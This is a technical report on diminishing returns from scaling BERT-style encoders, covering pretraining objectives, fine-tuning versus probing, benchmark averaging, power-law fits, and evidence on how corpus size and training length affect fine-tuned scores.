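# Diminishing returns from scaling BERT-style encoders: training text, parameters and fine-tuned performance

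## How encoders are pretrained, fine-tuned and tested

A BERT-style encoder is a neural network that reads a whole piece of text at once and turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word and its surroundings. People use those vectors to label text, to match one text with another, and to search. The family is named after BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Chatbots run on a different kind of network, but encoders are still widely used because they are cheap to run. The current uses listed in *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) include search systems that fetch documents for chatbots and filters that pick training text for larger models.

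BERT's training corpus contained about 3.3 billion words. Park and colleagues trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Whether an increase that large still improves an encoder depends on what the developer increased and on the test.

### Predicting a hidden word

Encoders and decoders are both transformers, which are stacks of layers in which each token draws information from other tokens through an operation called attention. In a decoder, the design behind chatbots, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, while in an encoder it can also attend to later ones. If the second word of "my dog is hairy" is hidden, a decoder has to predict it from "my" alone, so nearly any noun would fit. An encoder can also use "is hairy", which narrows the options to words such as "dog" and "cat". The decoder's restriction suits it to writing, because it can produce text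 by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. Encoders have no equally natural way to produce text.

Two-way attention creates a problem for training. If "dog" stayed in the input, information about it would reach its own position by way of the other words, and the prediction would be trivial. Masked language modelling (MLM) therefore takes the answer out of the input. For BERT it works like this:

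1. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000.
2. The training program picks 15% of the positions at random.
3. At 80% of the picked positions it substitutes a mask symbol, at 10% a random token ("my apple is hairy"), and at 10% it leaves the token alone.
4. The encoder processes the altered text and gives, for each picked position, a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
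5. The program computes the loss at the picked positions only, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

Write M for the set of picked positions, xᵢ for the original token at position i, and x̃ for the altered text. The loss is then

L = −(1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x̃).

If an encoder gives "dog" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

Step 3 uses the 80/10/10 split because the mask symbol never appears in the text an encoder processes in use. Since any token might be a substitute, training pushes the network to keep a usable vector at every position. Devlin and colleagues also tried masking every picked position. This made no real difference after fine-tuning on a labelled inference task (84.3% accuracy, against 84.2% with the split), but a name tagger that used BERT's outputs with the weights frozen scored 0.9 points lower.

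With a 15% masking ratio, an encoder gets about 77 predictions to learn from in a 512-token passage, while a decoder gets one at nearly every token. Devlin and colleagues found that MLM converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right training but surpassed it in accuracy almost immediately. The 15% ratio is a convention, and Park and colleagues tried ratios from 3% to 50%. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage followed another in the source, a task that its successor RoBERTa dropped.

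### What a developer can scale

Parameters are the weights that training adjusts. BERT-Base has 110 million of them, in 12 layers with vectors of 768 numbers. BERT-Large has 340 million, in 24 layers with vectors of 1,024.

Training text can be measured by two counts that are easy to confuse. The unique token count is the size of the corpus with each text counted once. BERT's corpus combined 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia with 0.8 billion words of books, and *ScholarBERT* (Hong, Ajith and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two figures as tokens. A tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces, so the true token count is probably somewhat higher than 3.3 billion.

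Training tokens are all the tokens the network processes, including repeats. BERT trained for a million steps of nominally 128,000 tokens each, for a total of 128 billion tokens, or about 40 passes over the corpus. But to save time, Devlin and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens instead of 512 for the first 90% of the steps. If each step still held 256 sequences, the actual total was closer to 43 billion tokens, or 13 passes.

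Corpus size and training length can vary separately. Hong and colleagues pretrained models on 1%, 10% and 100% of one collection of scientific articles for about the same number of steps, so unique tokens grew a hundredfold while training tokens barely changed. Park and colleagues tested two encoders at points during training, up to 8.8 trillion tokens. A plateau in performance in one design does not imply a plateau in the other.

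Compute ties the quantities together. A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, for N parameters and D training tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the way forward, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. For BERT-Large on the nominal token count this gives 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, and about a third of that on the lower count. The rule leaves out attention's own cost, which grows with the square of the text's length. In an encoder, D also includes the 85% of tokens that yield no prediction.

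### Fine-tuning and the frozen probe

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained encoder, which predicts hidden words, to a more useful task such as classifying film reviews. A developer replaces the output layer with a small new one and trains the whole network further on labelled examples. For a task with three possible labels, the new layer adds 3,072 weights to BERT-Large, and training also adjusts all 340 million existing ones. Fine-tuning takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data for most tasks, and say that anyone can reproduce each of their results in an hour or less on a single Google Cloud TPU. BERT-Large sometimes trained badly on small datasets, so they restarted fine-tuning several times and kept the run that did best on development data.

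A frozen probe keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a small classifier on the model's outputs. The same model can score very differently with a probe than with full fine-tuning. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports 57.7% for a linear probe and 74.7% for full fine-tuning on RTE, a small yes-or-no task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

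A probe does well if the output vectors already separate the classes in a simple way, while fine-tuning does well if the weights are a good starting point, even when the needed information is scattered through the layers. The ranking of two models can therefore change with the method. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) found such a change in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, which compared BERT-Base with ELMo, an earlier model that processes the text once in each direction, on SICK-E, another sentence-inference task. ELMo led by 86.3 to 84.8 with frozen features, but BERT-Base led by 85.8 to 83.3 with fine-tuning. The frozen features fed a fairly large task network, so this was not strictly a probe, but the result is still good evidence that the ranking can depend on the method.

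Two studies before BERT found mixed or vanishing gains from larger pretrained models, but both used frozen features. Devlin and colleagues found that their larger models kept improving under fine-tuning, and suspected that freezing the features had limited the earlier gains. If they were right, a probe's performance can level off as models grow even when fine-tuned performance would keep improving.

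Probe results can help predict fine-tuned performance. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) predicted the fine-tuned scores of 25 models, 20 of which they had deliberately damaged with scrambled text, from only three probe results per task. The error was 40% to 80% smaller than with random numbers as inputs. However, they searched for the best three probes for each task, which inflates the improvement, and on RTE most of the individual probing tasks predicted little or nothing.

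The choice between fine-tuning and training a linear probe on frozen features can also depend on how closely the test data resembles the training data. For image models, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that fine-tuning did better on five of six test sets that resembled the training data, while a linear probe did better on eight of ten that did not.

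Even when the whole network is fine-tuned, performance depends heavily on how a task uses the output. ELECTRA is an encoder pretrained by replaced-token detection, in which a small model swaps some tokens and ELECTRA identifies which ones. It does well on classification. In *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?*, Rep, Dukić and Šnajder (2024) fine-tuned it to represent each sentence as a single vector, an embedding, and compared pairs of sentences by the closeness of their vectors. The last layer of the base-size model scored about 67 out of 100 for correlation with human similarity ratings, compared with 83 for BERT-Base. Stopping at the third layer raised ELECTRA's score to 75. Rep and colleagues attribute the drop to the last layers being too specialised in detecting swapped tokens.

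### The tests

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled the GLUE benchmark from existing datasets. It has nine English tasks on single sentences or sentence pairs, with labelled training sets of 634 to 393,000 examples. Most of the tasks involve inference or paraphrase. The benchmark also comes with a diagnostic set that does not count towards the score. In one diagnostic item, which has the same form as the inference tasks, the model must decide whether "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird". The first sentence does not imply the second, although the second implies the first.

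SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension by giving a system a paragraph and a question. The system must either mark the words that answer the question or abstain. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the paragraph. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but a few words later it names the Bald Eagle Protection Act, a plausible wrong answer. The F1 score here measures word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer, and on an unanswerable question only abstaining earns credit. Humans score 89.5. A system that always abstains scores 48.9, so the useful part of the scale starts there rather than at zero.

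Named-entity recognition asks for the names in a text and their types. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", an example from Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, the right output is an organisation, a person and a location. F1 has another meaning in this task. Precision P is the share of the system's entities that are correct, recall R is the share of the true entities that it found, and

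F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A system that finds Ekeus and Baghdad but misses the U.N. has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. If it also marks "U.N. official" as the organisation, F1 falls to 0.67, because only exact matches count and the wrong span lowers precision to 2/3.

BEIR (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tests search on 18 datasets, which cover news, tweets, biomedical papers and fact-checking, among other material. For the query "Paul Auster novels", one right answer is the encyclopedia entry on *The New York Trilogy*. Researchers usually fine-tune an encoder on MS MARCO, a large set of web queries and matching passages, and then run it on BEIR without further training, so the score reflects how well the model carries over to new material. The score is nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents among the first ten results, and more credit for those ranked higher.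 If only one document is relevant, the model scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.5 for ranking it third and 0 for ranking it eleventh. Thakur and colleagues found that no method performed best on every dataset, and that BM25, an old keyword formula, was hard to beat.

MTEB is broader and concentrates on embeddings. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues released it in *MTEB* (2022) with 58 datasets, including BEIR's, across eight types of task. One item pairs a question from the StackExchange forums, "Command to display first few and last few lines of a file", with a post about combining the commands head and tail. The model has to give the two texts similar vectors although they share few words. For classification, MTEB fits a logistic regression on the vectors, so this part of the benchmark is a frozen probe. Many of the listed models have had extra training to produce good embeddings, so a high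 score may not reflect better pretraining.

### What an average hides

Each of the broad benchmarks produces a single score. GLUE's is an unweighted mean of accuracies, F1 scores and correlations, which are not on the same scale. CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, uses a correlation on which guessing scores zero, and its scores vary widely. In the results of Devlin and colleagues, BERT-Large's average is 2.5 points higher than BERT-Base's, and CoLA accounts for more than a third of that difference. BERT-Large's average is 80.5 on the official leaderboard but 82.1 in the paper, mainly because the paper leaves out a ninth task, on which no system had done better than always guessing the same answer.

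MTEB has a starker case. BERT without any embedding training averages 38.3, below the 42.0 of GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors that ignores context altogether. The parts explain how:

| MTEB score | BERT | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 61.7 | 57.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Retrieval | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Average over 56 English datasets | 38.3 | 42.0 |

BERT is the better classifier but is very poor at retrieval. Retrieval has 15 of the 56 datasets and summarisation has one, so the way scores are weighted also matters. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes two official averages for the current English version, one over datasets and one over task types. Applied to the 2022 results, the two averages put a pair of closely related models in different orders. GTR-Large scores 58.3 and ST5-XL 57.9 when averaged over datasets,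 but GTR-Large scores 57.8 and ST5-XL 58.0 when averaged over task types. *MMTEB* (2025), the multilingual successor, uses a voting method that combines the models' rankings on each task. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, tried 15 ranking schemes on varying selections of MMTEB's datasets, and only a small group of models stayed near the top throughout.

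The worst case for questions of scale is a change that helps one use and harms another. In one comparison by Park and colleagues, increasing the masking ratio from 15% to 30% lowered GLUE from about 88.9 to 88.3 and raised BEIR from 43.8 to 44.2, so the mean of the two scores fell by only about 0.1 points.

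## The difference between diminishing returns, a plateau and a ceiling

If an encoder's scores rise only slowly as it gets more text or more parameters, at least four different claims might describe the situation:

1. Gains are not proportional to the input. Ten times the text does not bring ten times the improvement.
2. Returns diminish. Each further doubling of an input still helps, but by less than the one before.
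3. Scores have reached a plateau, a range in which further scaling of one input gives no measurable gain on a given test.
4. The design has reached an architectural ceiling, a level that it cannot pass whatever the data, size or training method.

Writers often use "wall" without distinguishing between the three. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, plots chatbots' accuracy on a multiple-choice exam against training compute and fits an S-shaped curve that flattens towards a limit near 95%. The title describes diminishing returns as a wall, and the choice of an S-shaped curve also builds in a limit. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, use "wall" only for a curve on which more data increases the error. By that definition, large language models have not hit a wall, though Succi and colleagues still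 call the returns unsustainable.

### What a power law already implies

Most studies of scaling fit some version of one formula, a power law with a floor:

E(N) = c + A × N⁻ᵃ

- N is the amount of the input that the developer scales, such as parameters or training tokens, in multiples of the starting amount.
- E(N) is the error at that amount. It can be the pretraining loss, or the number of points by which accuracy falls short of 100.
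- c is the floor, the error that remains however large N becomes.
- A is the reducible error at the start, where N = 1.
- a is the exponent, a positive number that sets how fast the reducible error shrinks.

Doubling N multiplies the reducible error by 2⁻ᵃ, so it lowers the error by A × N⁻ᵃ × (1 − 2⁻ᵃ). The next doubling lowers it by 2⁻ᵃ times as much. Since 2⁻ᵃ is below 1 when a is positive, each gain is smaller than the one before it, even with no floor. Proportional gains are also impossible, because all the doublings together cannot remove more than A. A curve that follows the formula forever therefore fits the first two claims on the list, so neither claim is evidence that scaling has failed.

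Researchers find small exponents in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted the formula without a floor to decoders and found that each doubling of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. They saw no departure from the trend at the upper end, but noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Succi and colleagues point out that with an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates that with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, 0.05, it takes about a million times as much. These returns diminish severely but have not reached a plateau, whether or not further gains are worth the resources.

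### Three invented curves

Suppose a small encoder makes errors on 20% of test items, and the exponent is 0.1. The table shows its accuracy over six doublings of parameters in three hypothetical cases. In the first, error has no floor (c = 0, A = 20). In the second, 8 points of error are irreducible (c = 8, A = 12). In the third, accuracy rises as in the first case until the third doubling, then stays constant.

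| Parameters, relative to the start | No floor | Floor of 8 points | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| 8 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| 16 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| 32 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| 64 | 86.8 | 84.1 | 83.8 |

Scores vary between repeated runs at one size, and we can suppose that their standard deviation is half a point. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measured this variation for five sizes of BERT by pretraining each size ten times and fine-tuning each pretrained model five times. On MNLI, a large inference task in GLUE, accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Half a point is therefore too high for a large task, and probably too low for the small tasks on which BERT-Large sometimes trains badly.

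Suppose the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. One doubling after the hard stop, the stopped curve is only 1.1 points below the curve with no floor. The stopped curve, which is flat, and the floored curve, which is still rising, finish 0.3 points apart. The sixth doubling adds 0.6 points on the floored curve, but a researcher who trained one model at each of the last two sizes would see no gain, or a loss, about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 13 runs at each size.

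The examples so far have all used the same exponent. In practice nobody knows the exponent beforehand, which makes a floor much harder to detect. A curve with a floor of 8 points and an exponent of 0.2 stays within about a third of a point of the no-floor curve through all six doublings. After twenty doublings, the error would be 8.8 points with the floor and 5.0 without it, but the model would be a million times larger.

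Succi and colleagues explain how a steep power law with a floor can look like a shallower one without a floor. The observed slope on a log-log graph is the true exponent times the reducible share of the error. In the example, the slope starts at 0.2 × 12/20 = 0.12 and falls to 0.08, averaging close to 0.1.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) pretrained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted the power law with a floor to its error rate. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 better predicted the error between one and two billion examples. They recommend judging a fit by how well it predicts larger runs left out of the fit.

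Fitting the formula can also produce a large floor where none exists. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, simulated curves on which the error falls more slowly than a power law but still approaches zero, then fitted the formula to 11 noisy points covering a 164-fold range of resources. Depending on how strongly the curve bent, the fitted floor ranged from 1% to 98% of the lowest error in the data. In 117 published curves from vision, medicine and other fields, the median fitted floor was 96% of the lowest error, a value the simulation could produce without a floor. The fitted floor also changed with the choice of input, which a limit set by the benchmark itself should not do. On one image benchmark, it ranged from 0.085 to 0.124 depending on whether Ignatov plotted the same kind of error against parameters or against one of two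 measures of running time.

### Points, shares and costs

How fast returns seem to diminish depends on the units. On the no-floor curve, the first doubling of parameters adds 1.3 points of accuracy and the sixth adds 0.9, a mild decline. Every doubling removes the same share of the remaining error, 6.7%, so by that measure returns don't diminish. But the sixth doubling adds 32 times as many parameters as the first. If cost rises in proportion, the accuracy gained per dollar falls by a factor of about 45.

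All three descriptions are correct, and they suit different questions. Leaderboards report points, but a rise from 60 to 61 removes one error in 40, while a rise from 98 to 99 removes half of them. Measuring the share of error removed accounts for this difference. If there is a floor, however, the constant 6.7% applies only to the error above it, which a researcher cannot compute without a trustworthy estimate of the floor. Gain per unit of cost matters to whoever pays. Forethought objects that the usual graphs use a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same width, so a straight line can hide exponentially rising costs.

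Users may also care about how many steps a model can complete in a row without an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines this for chatbots. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the model has a 50% chance of completing a chain of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 138 at 99.5%, so a gain of half a percentage point doubles the length. Independence is a simplification, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step declined as the task went on. An encoder that has to find every name in a long contract might benefit in the same way, but one that labels single reviews does not.

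The units also affect what counts as a plateau. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025), which studies chatbots that use more computation per answer, defines a plateau as the range in which one more unit of input adds less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one point per doubling, even the no-floor curve has a plateau from the sixth doubling. That rule is sensible for deciding when to stop adding input, but it would count ordinary diminishing returns as a plateau. In this report, a plateau means no measurable gain, so any claim of a plateau depends on the smallest gain that the test could have detected.

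### Hard cases

Consider first an encoder that stops improving with more tokens while larger encoders continue to improve. Dervishi, Allauzen and colleagues (2025), in *Training compute-optimal transformer encoder models*, describe the pretraining loss of encoders with a formula for two inputs, which in the notation above is

L(N, D) = c + A × N⁻ᵃ + B × D⁻ᵇ

where N is model size (they count arithmetic operations per token rather than parameters), D is training tokens, and B and b play the same roles for tokens as A and a do for size. If N stays fixed while D grows, the last term vanishes and the loss levels off at c + A × N⁻ᵃ, above the floor c. So the formula predicts that any model of fixed size will eventually run into a plateau in tokens, and that a larger model will level off lower. This is a plateau for that model and that input, and no ceiling for the design.

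In an early example from speech recognition, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports the reverse case, in which the dataset is fixed and larger models lower the error until it settles at a level that depends on the size of the dataset.

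Even "size" can be too vague. Aßenmacher, Schulze and Heumann (2021), in *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models*, trained very small BERT-style encoders and averaged their scores on three GLUE tasks. Adding only layers brought the average to about 75%, where it levelled off, and adding only width brought it to about 72%. A moderately deep and moderately wide model reached 77.1% with half the parameters of the largest of these. Their widest model rose to 78.4% when they divided its attention into eight parallel parts ("heads") instead of two, which added no parameters, so the apparent limit on width came largely from using too few heads.

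Scores that fall as models grow are a different problem, because the formula cannot produce a fall. A deeper transformer could match a shallower one by letting its extra layers do nothing, so if it scores worse, the cause is probably training or fine-tuning rather than capacity. The speech study also covered text models whose error drifted above the trend on larger datasets, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Scores can also fall during a single training run. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) examines small models that get worse late in training and then level off. It attributes this to internal vectors of fewer than about 1,000 numbers, which are too short for the output layer to express the probabilities it needs. If this explanation is right, the limit is real for a given width, but a wider model of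 the same design avoids it.

Average accuracy can rise even as accuracy on some items falls. Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-Large was about 10 points more accurate on MNLI than a four-layer BERT, yet less reliable on at least 4% of the items. Some of those items had wrong or debatable labels, but others were labelled correctly.

Finally, an encoder may level off on one task and not on another. Sometimes the only difference is how small a gain each test can detect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest improvement over the best models of the time that each GLUE task could reliably detect. It was 1.6 points on MRPC, a paraphrase task with 1,725 test items, and 0.1 points on QQP, a question-matching task with 391,000. A larger encoder that gained half a point on both would probably seem to have stalled on MRPC.

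Downstream tasks can have different ceilings. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) models each task as having its own irreducible error, which would remain even if the pretraining error fell to zero. Mislabelled test items would cause such an error, as would a skill that only one task requires and the model's design lacks. A flat curve alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

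### The evidence each claim needs

Comparing almost any two gains that came from different amounts of added input is enough to show that gains are not proportional to input. Diminishing returns per doubling are hard to demonstrate directly. On the no-floor curve, the gains from the first and sixth doublings differ by only 0.4 points, and a researcher who compared just those two would need about fifty runs at each of the four sizes involved. Fitting a curve to all the sizes takes fewer runs but assumes the formula, which is why Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' check on larger models held back from the fit is important.

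A claim of a plateau has to state which input was increased, what was held fixed, and which test was used. Supporting it requires results from models well beyond the suspected stopping point, with training settings retuned for each size, and a margin of error narrow enough to rule out the gain that the earlier trend predicts. Testing a wide range of sizes helps more than repeating each run many times. In the invented example, the no-floor trend predicts a further gain of three points over the last three doublings, which is more than four times the standard deviation of a difference between single runs. Finding "no significant gain" between two neighbouring sizes is much weaker evidence of a plateau.

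A well-measured floor is not enough to establish an architectural ceiling. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) separates structure that a network could never represent from structure that it could represent but has not yet learned. The final floor can include noise in the data and persistent training errors as well as what the network cannot represent, and changing the training method can alter what the network ends up able to represent. To attribute the floor to the architecture, a researcher would have to vary the data, size, objective and tuning and find the same limit each time. Even then the claim would not be proven, because a single better result from the same design would refute it.

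A mathematical proof can establish that a ceiling exists. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) use known results from learning theory to show that the length of an embedding limits how many different sets of top-ranked documents a search can return, however much text the model is trained on. They also built a dataset of very simple queries on which leading embedding models fail. The limit arises because each document is represented by a single vector of fixed length, so it does not apply to everything an encoder can do.

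## What more pretraining text adds

Giving an encoder "more text" can mean enlarging the corpus, training for longer, or both. Many comparisons change both corpus size and training length, and some also change the source of the text.

In studies that separate corpus size from training length, enlarging the corpus beyond about a billion tokens has improved fine-tuned performance little. Longer training has continued to bring some improvement on the harder tasks, up to one or two trillion training tokens. Beyond that, the evidence comes mainly from a single pair of runs.

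### RoBERTa: ten times the text, then five times the steps

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT-Large's design but changed its training. They hid different words on each pass, dropped BERT's second pretraining task, used much larger batches and adopted a new tokeniser. They first trained on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia, comparable to BERT's corpus. They then enlarged the corpus to 160 GB while keeping the number of steps the same, and finally trained for more steps. Each batch held about 8,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps come to roughly 0.4 trillion training tokens.

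| | 16 GB, 100,000 steps | 160 GB, 100,000 steps | 160 GB, 300,000 steps | 160 GB, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Passes over the corpus (rough) | 100 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| MNLI | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| QNLI | 93.9 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| QQP | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| RTE | 84.5 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| SST-2 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
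| MRPC | 90.2 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| CoLA | 66.3 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| STS-B | 91.6 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| Mean of these eight GLUE tasks | 87.8 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 87.3 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

Training on ten times as much text raised the GLUE mean by 0.1 points and SQuAD 2.0 by 0.4. Training for five times as many steps raised them by 1.0 and 1.7. But RTE, a small and unstable task, strongly affects the GLUE mean. Its score fell by 1.8 points when the corpus grew and rose by 3.3 in the last stage. Without RTE, the extra text adds 0.3 points to the mean and the extra steps add 0.6. Longer training still helps more, but it takes five times the compute, whereas a larger corpus at the same number of steps takes no extra.

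Both effects are small compared with RoBERTa's earlier lead over BERT-Large. BERT-Large averaged about 84 on the same eight tasks and scored 81.8 on SQuAD 2.0, so RoBERTa was ahead by 3.8 and 5.5 points respectively before Liu and colleagues added more text. That lead comes from both the better recipe and at least three times as many training tokens as BERT had.

The added text came from news, web pages and stories, so it increased both the amount and the variety of training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. They saw no sign of overfitting in the longest run and expected further training to help. The SQuAD 2.0 score gives some support for that expectation, since it was still rising between 1.3 and 2.1 trillion training tokens.

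### A larger corpus for the same amount of training

*CamemBERT* offers a cleaner test of corpus size, because its large and small French web corpora came from the same source. Martin, Muller and colleagues (2019) trained encoders of BERT-Base's size for 100,000 steps on each of several corpora, including a 138 GB web corpus (32.7 billion tokens), a random 4 GB sample of it (about a billion tokens) and the French Wikipedia, also 4 GB. In 100,000 steps an encoder makes about 12 passes over the full web corpus and about 400 over a 4 GB corpus.

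| Pretraining text | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing | Named entities | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 4 GB | 97.45 | 88.75 | 89.86 | 78.32 |
| Web sample, 4 GB | 97.71 | 89.87 | 90.65 | 81.88 |
| Full web corpus, 138 GB | 97.79 | 89.88 | 91.55 | 81.55 |

Pretraining on thirty-three times as much web text made almost no difference to tagging or parsing (working out which word each word depends on). Accuracy on natural language inference was 0.3 points lower with the full corpus, which Martin and colleagues think may be due to chance because they pretrained each model only once. Replacing Wikipedia with the same amount of web text raised inference accuracy by 3.6 points. Wikipedia is uniform in style, while the inference test covers many genres, including speech.

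Variety in the training text may help only up to a point. Park and colleagues' training mixture already combined web pages, code, academic papers and mathematics. They tried several schedules that changed the proportions during training, but scores after fine-tuning barely changed.

Named-entity recognition was the only French task that improved with the full corpus, gaining 0.9 points. Martin and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger corpus contains more names. But the advantage disappeared when they froze the encoders and fed the outputs to a separate tagging network (91.83 with the full corpus, 91.90 with the sample). If the encoder had simply learned more names from the larger corpus, one would expect its frozen outputs to show some benefit too.

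Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues obtained a similar result with T5, a transformer with both an encoder and a decoder. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) summarises their test, in which every model processed about 34 billion training tokens, drawn from corpora of between 8 million and 34 billion words. Models that repeated a corpus of about 500 million words some 70 times could perform about as well on downstream tasks as models that trained on each sentence only once. The paper also describes a study by Micheli, d'Hoffschmidt and Fleuret, who pretrained French BERT-style models on 10 MB to 4 GB of text. On question answering, 100 MB did about as well as the larger corpora.

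These experiments all held training length fixed, and none used a very long run. With 4 GB of French text, the validation loss was still falling after 400 passes, so the model was still learning from even this small corpus. The results show that a few hundred million to a billion tokens can be enough for the training lengths tested, but a much longer run might need more.

### Longer training on the same corpus

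Martin and colleagues also followed their scores during training. Parsing and named-entity recognition levelled off after about 22,000 steps, or roughly 90 billion training tokens. Inference accuracy was still creeping up at 100,000 steps. They then compared 100,000 steps with 500,000, this time on a web corpus with stricter filtering:

- Inference rose by 0.8 points on the validation data and by 1.5 on the test data.
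- Tagging and parsing changed by 0.3 points or less on the validation data.
- Named-entity recognition rose by 1.2 points on the validation data but fell by 0.2 on the test data, so it is unclear whether longer training helped.

RoBERTa's longer runs follow a similar pattern. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 steps added 0.2 points on question matching (QQP) and 1.7 on reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0). Martin and colleagues conclude that the number of steps matters more for more complex tasks. The evidence fits, although an encoder that already scores 98% on a simple task also has less room to improve.

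### Which skills level off early

Zhang and colleagues studied individual skills over a much wider range of corpus sizes. They compared 12 RoBERTa-type encoders, three each pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with RoBERTa-Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

One of their tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit. The encoder is right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher likelihood, so the test needs no fine-tuning, and guessing scores 50%. The table gives averages over the three encoders of each size, for the whole test and for three of its twelve categories. The determiner–noun agreement items contrast phrases such as "these books" and "these book". The island effects items test the restrictions that rule out questions such as "What did Ann meet the man who wrote?". The quantifier items include pairs such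 as "Nobody ate more than two cookies", which is acceptable, and "Nobody ate at least two cookies", which is not.

| Words of pretraining text | All of BLiMP | Determiner–noun agreement | Island effects | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 65.8 |
| 10 million | 72.0 | 90.7 | 50.6 | 61.3 |
| 100 million | 78.4 | 94.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| 1 billion | 81.8 | 95.7 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
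| About 30 billion | 85.4 | 97.0 | 80.7 | 69.8 |
| Humans | 88.6 | 92.2 | 84.9 | 86.6 |

Scores on agreement had nearly stopped improving by 10 million words of pretraining text. Scores on island effects had hardly begun to improve by then, and they rose another 19 points after 100 million. Scores on quantifiers never improved much. The overall score kept rising, but by less for each tenfold increase in text. Three successive tenfold increases added 13.4, 6.4 and 3.4 points, and the final thirtyfold increase added 3.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that encoders can learn most linguistic features from 100 million words. That holds for the average, but some parts of grammar clearly require more text.

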